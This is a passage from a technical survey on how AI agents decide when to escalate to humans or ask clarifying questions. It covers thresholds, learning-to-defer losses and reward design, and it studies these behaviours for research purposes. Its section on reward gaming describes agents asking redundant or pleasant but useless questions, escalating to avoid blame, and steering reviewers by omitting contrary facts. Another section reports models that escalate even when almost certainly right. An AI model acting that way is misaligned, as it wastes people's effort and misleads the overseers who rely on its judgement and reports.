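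The sample near the threshold also contains too many requests from below it, because reviewers see all of those but only the audited requests from above. If the shop uses requests within 0.02 of the threshold and audits a fifth of those above it, the rule settles at about 0.907 instead of 0.90. The shop can correct this by using only a random fifth of the requests just below the threshold.

Delayed labels can make the threshold overshoot. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, where 20% of answers are wrong, and 200 labels arrive at once. A step of 0.001 would raise it by a total of 0.6, far past 1, while a step of 0.0001 would raise it by 0.06, to 0.86. The shop can also discard labels for requests that are no longer near the threshold. Complaints reveal errors before the shop can count any decision as right, so it should wait to enter each week's decisions together.

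### Asking in order to learn

A new agent has no logged outcomes, and once it stops asking about a group of requests, it gets no more labels for that group unless somebody audits its decisions. Suppose the agent asks about each group until its average accuracy there reaches 0.90 over at least three reviews. On the hardest requests, where it is right 70% of the time, there is a 34% chance that its first three answers are all correct. It then stops asking about those requests, and without audits it gets no later evidence that could correct the mistake.

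Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. For each level of confidence, their method calculates the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the labels so far, and escalates if that estimate is below the threshold. With no labels, the estimate is 0, so the agent asks for help. As labels come in, the estimate rises towards the true accuracy.

Over 100,000 of the shop's requests, with no queue for reviewers, an agent using their formula would ask about roughly 270 of the easiest requests and 5,900 of the middle group before it started acting alone on each group. The middle group takes far longer because the agent's accuracy there, 0.92, is hard to distinguish from the threshold of 0.90. But a review there costs only $0.60 more than it saves, compared with $2.40 in the easiest group. Learning adds about $4,200, or 3%, to the $138,000 the shop would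 pay if it knew the best threshold from the start. Saketos and colleagues prove that this extra cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases when every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, and roughly with the square root in the worst case. They also prove that no method can do much better in general.

They tested the method in simulations based on two language models' answers to mathematics and medical exam questions, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. Over 100,000 mathematics questions, treating agreement as accuracy worked about as well as learning the true accuracy. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, and even the larger model's unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time. Treating agreement as accuracy on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as the best learning method.

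The analysis assumes that the accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once a level has passed the test under a fixed threshold, the method collects no more labels for it, so it would not detect a later drop in the agent's accuracy. Random audits take more work in the long run, but they keep supplying labels.

### Separate thresholds for small groups

An agent may be overconfident about electronics and underconfident about clothing, in which case one threshold suits neither. Separate thresholds would help, but each would be based on less data. Suppose the shop has checked 20 electronics requests near the threshold and found four wrong, twice the target rate of 10%. Even if the true error rate were 10%, four or more errors would occur in about 13% of such samples.

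A common compromise, called shrinkage, pulls the group's estimate towards the overall rate:

estimated error rate = (errors in the group + k × overall error rate) / (cases in the group + k)

The number k measures how similar the groups are. If their true error rates typically differ from the average by about four percentage points, k should be about 56. The estimate for electronics is then (4 + 5.6) / 76, or 12.6%, so the shop should raise the threshold for electronics a little, but by less than if it used the raw 20%. With 500 checked cases, the estimate would depend mostly on the group's own record. If errors in one group cost more, the shop can recalculate that group's threshold from the new cost without extra data.

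### Training the predictor and the deferral rule together

All of these methods leave the agent's answers unchanged and adjust only when it asks. Learning to defer goes further and trains the model that answers, called the predictor, together with the rule that decides when to hand a case to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the quantity to minimise, now usually called the deferral loss:

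L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

In this formula, x is a case, y is its right answer, h(x) is the predictor's answer and m is the expert's answer. The rule r(x) equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when it does not. Each expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The loss is therefore the error rate of the predictor and expert as a team. An operator can add a penalty for each deferral. For the shop, this penalty would be 0.10, the ratio of its two costs.

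Joint training can help when the predictor is too simple to do everything well. Suppose a small model can learn the refund rules for either clothing or electronics, but not both, and the reviewer is an expert on electronics. If the model is trained alone on all requests, it becomes mediocre at both, but with joint training it can learn the clothing rules thoroughly and pass electronics requests to the reviewer.

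Mozannar and Sontag tested a similar situation 200 times on artificial data. Their method was right 6.4 percentage points more often, on average, than a system that first trained its predictor and then added deferral. This gain required a setting that made the predictor ignore every case the expert got right. The version they proved a guarantee for did no better than the two-step system.

### Replacing a loss that cannot be optimised directly

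Training a model usually involves calculating how a tiny change in its parameters would affect the loss. The deferral loss changes only when a decision flips, and a tiny change usually flips none, so the calculation gives zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to improve the model. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer. For a refund, the model divides a total probability of 1 among "pay", "decline" and "ask". The loss on one training case is

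−log P(right answer) − 1{expert is right} × log P(ask)

The first term rewards probability on the right answer. The second rewards probability on "ask", but only in cases where the expert is right.

Suppose the policy covers a certain kind of request 70% of the time and the reviewer is right 97% of the time. The loss is lowest when the three options receive probabilities in the ratio 0.70 to 0.30 to 0.97, or about 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49. "Ask" has the highest probability, so the system defers. In general, the system defers when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the system's best answer. A more general version of the loss allows a separate cost for each option. With the shop's $3 fee, the system then defers when its best answer has less than a 0.87 chance of being right, which matches the threshold calculated earlier for this reviewer.

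Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the deferral loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Real projects have neither, so consistency rules out some bad surrogates but does not guarantee that a consistent one will work well in practice.

The surrogate also gives poor estimates of how often the expert is right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) show in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the implied estimate is P(ask) / (1 − P(ask)), which exceeds 1 whenever P(ask) is above one half. In a test with small images and a simulated expert, the estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the images. An operator can't use such an estimate to recalculate a threshold when the cost of a review changes.

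To fix this, they train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option, including one for whether the expert will be right. This one-versus-all method is consistent and always gives an estimate between 0 and 1. It reduced the expected calibration error from 7.6% (after capping the old estimates at 1) to 3.0%, with equal or better accuracy on most tasks. Its main disadvantages are that the probabilities of the answers no longer add up to 1, and that it may do worse when data are scarce or some answers are very rare.

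### Guarantees for models of limited size

Consistency assumes a model that can represent any function, but joint training matters most for models that can't. A second guarantee, realizable consistency, covers some of these cases. It requires that if some model of the chosen type would make no errors as part of the team, minimising the surrogate finds such a model. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024), Mozannar et al. (2023) showed that neither the original surrogate nor the one-versus-all version has this property.

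This is probably because the original surrogate penalises the model for giving the right answer a low probability, even when the expert is right and the system is going to defer. A small model then wastes capacity on cases that the expert will handle. The 2023 paper proposed a loss that adds the probabilities of the right answer and of "ask" before taking the logarithm, so a model that puts all its probability on "ask" pays no penalty when the expert is right. The paper left open whether the new loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao and colleagues proved that it is, and described a family of losses with both properties.

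Other work extends these methods to several experts. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, add one deferral option per expert and give more weight to experts with lower costs. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) derive losses with the realizable guarantee for several experts, including when the predictor is already trained and only the deferral rule is learned. This last case is closer to that of an agent built on a commercial language model, which the shop cannot retrain on its reviewers' record.

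A system can also choose what information to get for an expert, such as a courier's delivery record for a refund reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) shows that multiplying one loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of information can pick the wrong expert. In its example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But the multiplied loss favors the second expert, scoring the first at 0.60 and the second at 0.40. It counts the 0.90 penalty against the first expert even though nobody would choose that option. The paper proposes a different loss that avoids this error and can learn from records in which some of the information is missing.

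### What the logs do not contain

Most of these methods need both the right answer and the expert's answer for every training case. The shop normally has neither answer for the 900 refund requests that the agent decides alone.

For the 100 escalated requests, the shop treats the reviewer's answer as the right answer, so the reviewer appears to be right every time. A system trained on this log would learn to defer too often. To find out how often reviewers are wrong, the shop needs a second opinion or a later outcome for some of these requests.

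Mozannar and Sontag tried to fill in missing expert answers. They had human labels for 5,000 images but only the correct answers for another 50,000. They trained a small model on the 5,000 to predict when people make mistakes, and used its predictions in place of the missing labels. The resulting jointly trained system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for a system that trained its predictor separately. But it deferred more than twice as many images to people, 48% compared with 21%. At the shop's prices, 1,000 such cases would cost about $2,560 with joint training and $2,090 without. Neither system took the cost of asking into account, so this comparison doesn't show which would be cheaper after tuning.

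An alternative is to choose which cases to ask the expert about. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps a set of possible models of the expert's mistakes and asks the expert about cases on which these models disagree. According to the paper's bounds, halving the remaining error takes roughly four times as many answers if the cases are chosen at random, but only a fixed number more with this method. The proof assumes that some combination of predictor and deferral rule makes no errors, and that the expert's errors follow a pattern that one of the models captures exactly, which is unlikely with human reviewers.

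Other researchers do without complete data and learn from whatever feedback each decision produces. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system learns only whether its own answer was right if it answered, or whether the expert was right if it deferred. This is called bandit feedback, after gambling machines that reveal only the payout of the lever you pull. The method also allows for experts who come and go or become less reliable.

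This setting still assumes more feedback than the shop has, because nobody tells the agent whether an unreviewed refund was right. The method also explores by occasionally choosing an option at random, and one of those options is the wrong answer. That is acceptable when labelling images in a test, but a shop would not want its agent to pay or refuse refunds at random. With audits and pessimistic estimates, the agent explores only by asking for more reviews. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) also objects to bandit methods because a single reward does not capture both the quality of deferral decisions and the number of expert labels requested.

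### Learning when a robot should hand over control

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when a robot is still learning and a human supervisor can take over the controls. In ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021), the operator specifies how much human intervention is available, and the system sets its thresholds accordingly. The robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it predicts that it will fail.

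A refund agent with 60 reviews available per 1,000 requests could do the same by setting its confidence threshold so that 6% of recent requests fall below it. This needs no labels or cost estimates. However, the agent will keep asking for help with 6% of requests even after it improves or the requests become harder.

A system can instead learn when to ask from people's opinions of its requests. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, presents one such method, AGSA. One model drives a simulated car, and a second, the gate, decides when to call a person. After each call, the person says whether it was justified, drives for a few steps, and then says whether this stretch went better than the previous one. The gate learns to estimate the long-term value of calling and of not calling, and calls when calling has the higher value.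 The driving model receives a penalty for its action just before each call.

The researchers tested AGSA with college students who were new to the simulator, and added random delays to the controls. People were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps. The trained car completed 40% of its test drives without help. The best competing method completed 19% and required a person to watch all 20,000 training steps. AGSA also had the fewest safety violations during training. In the final tests, some methods had fewer violations than AGSA, but they rarely or never finished a drive.

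In separate tests on simulated walking robots, with trained models standing in for people, Xue and colleagues found that removing the comparisons between stretches lowered performance more than removing the judgements of the gate's calls. An agent may therefore learn more from knowing how things went afterwards than from being told "you need not have asked". AGSA still has a gap like the one in the refund log, because people rate the calls the gate makes but not the moments when it should have called and did not.

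### When a tuned threshold is enough

For most agents built on large language models, a tuned threshold is the better starting point. The operator often cannot retrain the model, has expert answers for only a small share of cases, and may need to change at short notice how errors are weighed against escalations. A few hundred checked cases near the threshold are enough to correct a large error in its position, and a remaining error of one or two percentage points does little harm.

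The theory also suggests that joint training helps a capable model less. Charusaie and colleagues compared it with training the predictor first and the deferral rule afterwards. With well-chosen families of models, the worst-case difference in error rate is at most the complexity of the deferral rule divided by that of the predictor. If the predictor is 100 times as complex, the difference is at most one percentage point. In their image recognition experiments, the advantage of joint training shrank as the predictor grew, and two-step training did better when experts had labelled only a small part of the data.

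Joint training is more promising for a small model with a narrow task, many cases that experts have already answered, and experts whose strengths differ from its own. A hospital that trains its own image classifier and has its radiologists' past readings might qualify. A middle option is to leave the model unchanged and learn a deferral rule that uses more than the model's confidence. If refund reviewers are right 99% of the time on clothing but only 80% on electronics, the thresholds at the shop's costs are 0.89 and 0.70. The shop can set both without retraining once it has used second opinions to measure its reviewers' accuracy.

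## Training language models to ask at the right time

A tuned threshold sits outside the model, but in many agents the language model itself decides whether to stop and ask, and what to ask. Training can change both decisions. Most training so far, though, uses calculated labels and simulated users instead of the feedback a working agent gets.

### The thresholds that models start with

The eight models whose thresholds DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured came in pairs from four families. They had to predict recorded human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. (A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a side check.)

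A model may escalate because it is cautious or because it has low confidence in its prediction. To separate the two, the researchers put an accuracy signal in the prompt, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. Each threshold below is the accuracy at which a straight line fitted to the model's escalation rates crosses 50%.

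| Family | Model with the lower threshold | Model with the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mini: 53% | nano: 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the line never fell to 50%, so the model tended to escalate even when the signal indicated that its prediction was almost certainly correct. The larger model is more cautious in the Qwen family but less cautious in the GPT-5 family, so an operator can't guess the threshold from a model's size. These figures are rough because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

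A model's estimate of its own accuracy doesn't predict its threshold either. Mixtral behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, the highest estimate of the eight models, yet it was among the most reluctant to act. Models whose only alternative to answering is to abstain have similar built-in thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o declined to answer half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and it declined gradually more often as its confidence fell.

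### Telling the model what errors cost

The easiest way to move such a threshold is to state in the prompt how much worse it is to act on a wrong answer than to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added one sentence saying that it is four times as bad, which makes the best threshold 1 − 1/4, or 75%. They counted how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating, with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

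| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are less damning than they look, because the model didn't know the cost ratio. They mostly show how far its default behaviour was from a 75% threshold. The second row is more worrying for Qwen, which had both numbers it needed but hardly used them. Reasoning let it use them. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight on a problem that takes one multiplication. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so the last two rows are less precise.

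*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that neither the models' stated confidence nor their choice to answer or abstain changed much. An operator who writes "mistakes are very expensive" into a prompt should therefore check that this changes how often the model escalates.

### Fine-tuning on worked calculations

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the answers it should give. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on responses that follow a fixed pattern: read the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. The examples came from three of the four main data sets and used six cost ratios between 2 and 50.

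The fine-tuned model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases in every test, across all the ratios and several ways of phrasing the costs. It got 100% on the film ratings, which it had never seen in training. So it had learned the procedure rather than just memorising answers for particular tasks.

When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At extreme cost ratios this did little harm, because any accuracy in that range leads to the same decision. But at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. At the refund shop's ratio of 10, an agent that assumed 80% accuracy for every request would calculate 10 × 0.20 = 2 and escalate all 1,000, at a cost of $3,000.

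This experiment shows that a fairly small model can learn to apply a threshold. It provides little evidence about learning from feedback, because the right answers in the training data came from applying the formula to an accuracy printed in the prompt, not from reviewers' replies or customers' complaints. The model didn't have to learn how often it is right on each kind of case, which is harder than applying a threshold.

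An operator could supply that missing number from a record of checked cases. But once the software has a reliable probability and two costs, one line of code can compare them without training. Fine-tuning becomes useful when the agent has to infer the costs from ordinary language, as when a customer mentions that the replacement has to arrive before Saturday's wedding.

### A reward for the outcome and a charge per question

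Reinforcement learning needs no worked answers. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score for an agent that can ask is

reward = 1 if the final decision is right, 0 if it is wrong, minus a charge for each question

If a reply always leads to the right decision, Chow's rule applies again, and the agent does better by asking when its chance of being right is below 1 − charge. The charge therefore sets the escalation threshold, whether or not the designer intends it to. The table shows what the refund agent would learn from four charges if training worked perfectly.

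| Charge per question | Threshold learned | Requests escalated | Total cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 400 | $1,560 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 100 | $1,380 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | $1,980 |

A penalty of 0.01 for asking produces an agent that always asks, while a penalty of 0.35 produces one that never does. The right penalty is 3/30, or 0.1, the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If some errors are more serious than others, they need larger penalties, or the agent will treat permanently deleting a file like misplacing a thumbnail.

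Even with the right penalty for asking, the agent may never learn to ask, because training can only compare behaviours that the agent tries. If it asks in 1% of its attempts and makes five attempts at each request, about 95% of the groups of five contain no question, and those groups provide no evidence that asking would have helped.

### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and what to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with a training method called CIGAsk. The main test uses questions about financial tables, about 16% of which are ambiguous. For example, one question is about an operating loss but doesn't specify the year, and the table has columns for both 2018 and 2019. The model can think, ask a clarifying question or answer. During training, GPT-4o plays the user and is given the question the user meant.

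The reward has three parts. The first is the word overlap between the model's final answer and the correct one, scored from 0 to 1.

The second, counterfactual information gain, scores each question by how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

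gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply "2019" raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.9, the gain is about 0.81. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.24. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" gets a vague reply and almost no reward.

The third part rewards the decision to ask. It relies on labels in the data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

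| | The model asks | The model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

This asymmetric bonus also implies a threshold. If a request has probability a of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) and not asking earns −0.3a, so asking is better when a exceeds one third. Scaling all the bonuses equally doesn't change this threshold, only their weight against the other two parts of the reward. CIGAsk also rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which probably raises the actual threshold a little. One third is far too high for an operator who thinks a missed question is nine times as bad as an unneeded one. The difference in reward between asking and not asking would have to be nine times as large for ambiguous requests as for clear ones, and here it is only twice as large.

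The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.795 on its answers, compared with 0.312 when the same model always answered directly and 0.177 when it always asked first. When a prompt let it choose, it asked questions on about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Fine-tuning on about 1,300 example conversations raised the score to 0.581, but the fine-tuned model never asked a question.

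After reinforcement learning, the model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. If 160 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous, the model asks about 140 of those and 218 of the clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions are unneeded. The choice of starting model affected the rate of unneeded questions more than any setting of the reward did. With the same training, another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

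Removing parts of the reward shows what each does.

| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No asymmetric bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

In the last row, well-formed questions carried no penalty, but the model still hardly asked any. This is the problem of untried behaviour, and the bonus contributes most to solving it. Without the bonus, about twice as many of the model's questions were also malformed. Some restated the request, and in others the model wrote the user's reply itself.

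Freezing the copy that scores the replies matters a lot. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607. The size of the bonus seems to matter too, since bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 both gave lower scores, about 0.70, than a bonus of 0.3. But each result comes from a single training run, and the comparison used the same test questions as the main result, so 0.3 may have done better partly by luck.

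### Questions for software tasks

A bug report can lack several things at once, and an agent has to choose which to ask for. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software issues and found that a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 of the altered reports. Missing error messages and descriptions of the failure seemed to reduce success most, followed by missing details of how to make the fix, though the estimates are too uncertain to confirm that order.

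The obvious reward for a question is whether the agent then fixes the bug. The researchers rejected it because each set of questions would require a full run of the coding agent, with up to 30 steps, and the result would not show which question had helped. They scored the questions themselves in four stages:

1. The report does not already contain the answer.
2. The question is specific to this issue and does not repeat another one.
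3. The user could answer it, which in practice means that the original, complete report contains the answer.
4. The question asks for a kind of information that affects success, weighted by the measured effects.

A set of questions that fails a stage gets a reward of zero and skips the later stages. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the four scores. The order of the stages prevents some ways of gaming the reward. For example, a question about information already in the report is very easy to answer, so it would score well at stage three if stage one had not removed it.

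The researchers used this reward to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks its questions before a separate agent starts work.

| Who asks | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three issues out of 250, which could easily be chance. CLARITI's main advantage is that it did as well with 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask for error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Without the third stage, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Questions that users can't answer therefore seem to do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless text. CLARITI could still improve a lot, because only about 37% of its questions had an answer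 in the complete report.

The reward has no penalty per question, but it averages scores across questions, so a weak extra question lowers the reward, and that alone discourages long lists. Every issue in training was missing information, so CLARITI learned much more about what to ask than about whether to ask. For one issue it asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute CLARITI's lack of questions there to a side effect of the reward and do not claim that the model learned when not to ask.

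*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) uses one model to decide whether to ask and another to write the question. The system answers questions about photographs, such as whether a picture was taken in the first or second half of the year, where the answer depends on the hemisphere. The first model learns from labelled examples, and the second is trained with reinforcement learning. An operator can therefore change how often the system asks questions without changing how it words them.

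### Working out a question's value as it arises

A model trained to decide when to ask learns behavior that reflects the penalties and users in its training. Another approach is to calculate, for each request, whether a question is worth asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask the user a question or act now. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For a possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's reply under each meaning, works out the best action after that reply and estimates how good the result would be. It asks the question if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting now.

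Suppose the refund agent thinks the customer who wrote "wrong size, please sort this out" is 60% likely to want an exchange and 40% likely to want a refund. A wrong guess costs $30 and a question costs $3. Sending an exchange without asking would cost 0.4 × $30 = $12 on average, so the agent should ask. If the customer could see the planned exchange before it ships and correct it at a cost of $5, acting without asking would cost only 0.4 × $5 = $2 on average, so the agent should go ahead. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, so a threshold on confidence alone would produce the same decision in both.

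Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on those corrections. In this comparison, which used a small Llama model, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method.

In a second test, on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it could draw on examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat, by about six points, a system that asked at every opportunity.

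As the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort without this structure, it asked fewer questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that the extra effort goes mostly into composing a better answer and little into considering whether to ask.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one. It also depends on the weights the model assigns to the user's possible meanings, and it can't find the right meaning if that meaning isn't among the candidates.

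For code, a system can check whether a question matters by running programs based on different answers. CONTRA (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first collects many candidate questions and drops those that are irrelevant or already answered. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input, then chooses up to five of the remaining questions to ask.

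The agreement rule addresses a weakness in an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, which asks for clarification when programs written from the same instructions produce different results. A bug in one program can cause that difference even when the instructions are clear.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four language models on 419 vague programming tasks and 80 fully specified ones. On average, 45% of its questions matched one that the benchmark's designers considered necessary, and it asked 38% of the necessary questions. When the models decided for themselves, 42% of their questions matched, but they asked only 19% of the necessary ones.

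Better questions improved the code only a little. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs for vague tasks passed their tests, compared with 62.5% when the model decided for itself. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%. The improvement may be small because a model can guess the usual interpretation without asking, or write a faulty program even after asking.

CONTRA also doesn't account for how likely each answer is. It can still ask when 99 users in 100 would want the same behaviour, whereas REVOIR would probably act without asking. A refund agent could combine the two ideas by drafting its decision under each plausible reply. If it would pay the refund whichever size the customer ordered, it has no reason to ask about the size.

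### How an agent can game the reward

An agent in training learns whatever earns the reward, which may differ from good judgement about asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe two failures that occur without the early stages of their reward. The model can ask for information it already has, such as which exit code a build returns after being told that the build fails with exit code 1. It can also settle on a few stock questions about versions and steps to reproduce the bug, which score passably for almost any issue.

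The reward that Cao and colleagues use has similar loopholes. It gives 0.5 for a question that ends in a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, and an additional amount for certain keywords. It also gives 0.5 if the reply changes the system's final answer, whether or not the new answer is right, so a question that led the system to abandon a correct answer would earn the same 0.5. The researchers do not report such behaviour, and another part of the reward, similarity to a question written by a person, discourages it. CIGAsk's information gain is safer in this respect because it rewards only movement towards the correct answer.

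Penalizing an agent for each question it asks encourages long questions. In the software tests, GPT-5 nano asked for the full build process, the exact commands, the use of two build tools and any custom scripts, all in what counted as a single question. REVOIR's penalty depends on the number of words that the agent writes and the user has to write back, which is closer to the real burden.

User ratings create a different problem. People may like a question because it is polite, easy to answer or makes the agent look careful. Suppose the refund agent asks, "You mentioned that the parcel was late. Would you like me to take that into account?" Most customers would say yes and think well of the agent, but the policy ignores late delivery, so their answer doesn't change the decision. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to ask pleasant questions that have no effect. The reward should depend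 on what happened after the reply, and ratings should be used at most to judge the wording.

Escalation can also become a way to avoid blame. Suppose the agent loses 30 points for each wrong decision of its own and 3 points for each escalation, with no further penalty if the reviewer gets the case wrong. It will escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 0.90, because that improves its score. This includes the hardest refunds, where the reviewer is right only 78% of the time and a review costs the shop more than it saves.

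Scoring the agent on the final outcome, whoever made the decision, fixes this and lowers the threshold on these requests to 0.68. But the agent can then improve its score by steering the reviewer, which is useful if it presents the evidence well and harmful if it leaves out contrary facts. Planted cases with known answers can help show which it is doing.

### Simulated users and real logs

CIGAsk, CLARITI, REVOIR and CONTRA get their replies from a language model or from text that already contains the answer. These simulated users reply at once, know what they want and never click "approve" just to dismiss a message. An agent trained with them will overestimate how much asking helps. In the refund example, an agent trained with a simulated reviewer who is always right learns a threshold of 0.90, no matter how often real reviewers are wrong.

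CIGAsk's results depend on the quality of the simulated user's replies. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with smaller models in the role of the user. A 7-billion-parameter model worked about as well, but with a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent ended up asking questions on only 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulated user's reply matched its intended meaning only once. Asking less is a reasonable response to useless replies, but the reward is no higher for a good question that gets a bad reply than for a bad question.

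Human annotators agreed with REVOIR's simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This supports using the simulated user to judge answers, but it doesn't show how patient real users would be by the twentieth question.

None of the training experiments described here uses a log of real escalations, which would contain the tired, hurried and mistaken replies that simulations leave out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's data record real human decisions, but their escalation labels come from the cost formula. The AGSA driving experiment came closer because people judged the agent's actual calls for help, but those people were students in a simulator.

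These methods could not use real logs directly. CIGAsk needs the correct answer to every request and a label for whether the request was ambiguous. A shop lacks both for most of the refunds its agent decides alone, and an unneeded escalation is weak evidence that the agent was wrong to escalate. Without provisional answers and audits, a model trained on the log would inherit its blind spots, which are harder to find in a model than in a threshold.

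A modest use of real data looks more practical. Developers can train the agent with simulated users whose errors, delays and refusals are as frequent as those in the log, then set the final threshold on real checked cases.

### Whether to show the model the costs

Reasoning about costs helped GPT-5-mini choose correctly. This seems to conflict with the finding that a 10:1 cost rule in the prompt changed the probabilities Kudum and colleagues' reviewers gave for the same code.

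DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the accuracy in the prompt, so the model only had to apply the costs to it. But Kudum and colleagues' reviewers had to estimate the probability themselves while seeing the costs. Reasoning about costs helps when the probability is already given, but seeing the costs can do harm while the model is still estimating it.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured both effects in the same models. They gave six small models cases from 20 data sets, such as a student's record from which to predict whether the student would drop out. Each model first estimated the probability without seeing the costs. Then, in a new conversation, it saw the same evidence with the costs, estimated the probability again and chose an action.

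When the models answered without reasoning, their probabilities changed by 0.16 to 0.24 once costs appeared, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated. Asking for reasoning made the larger models' decisions fairly consistent, but most models' probabilities still changed.

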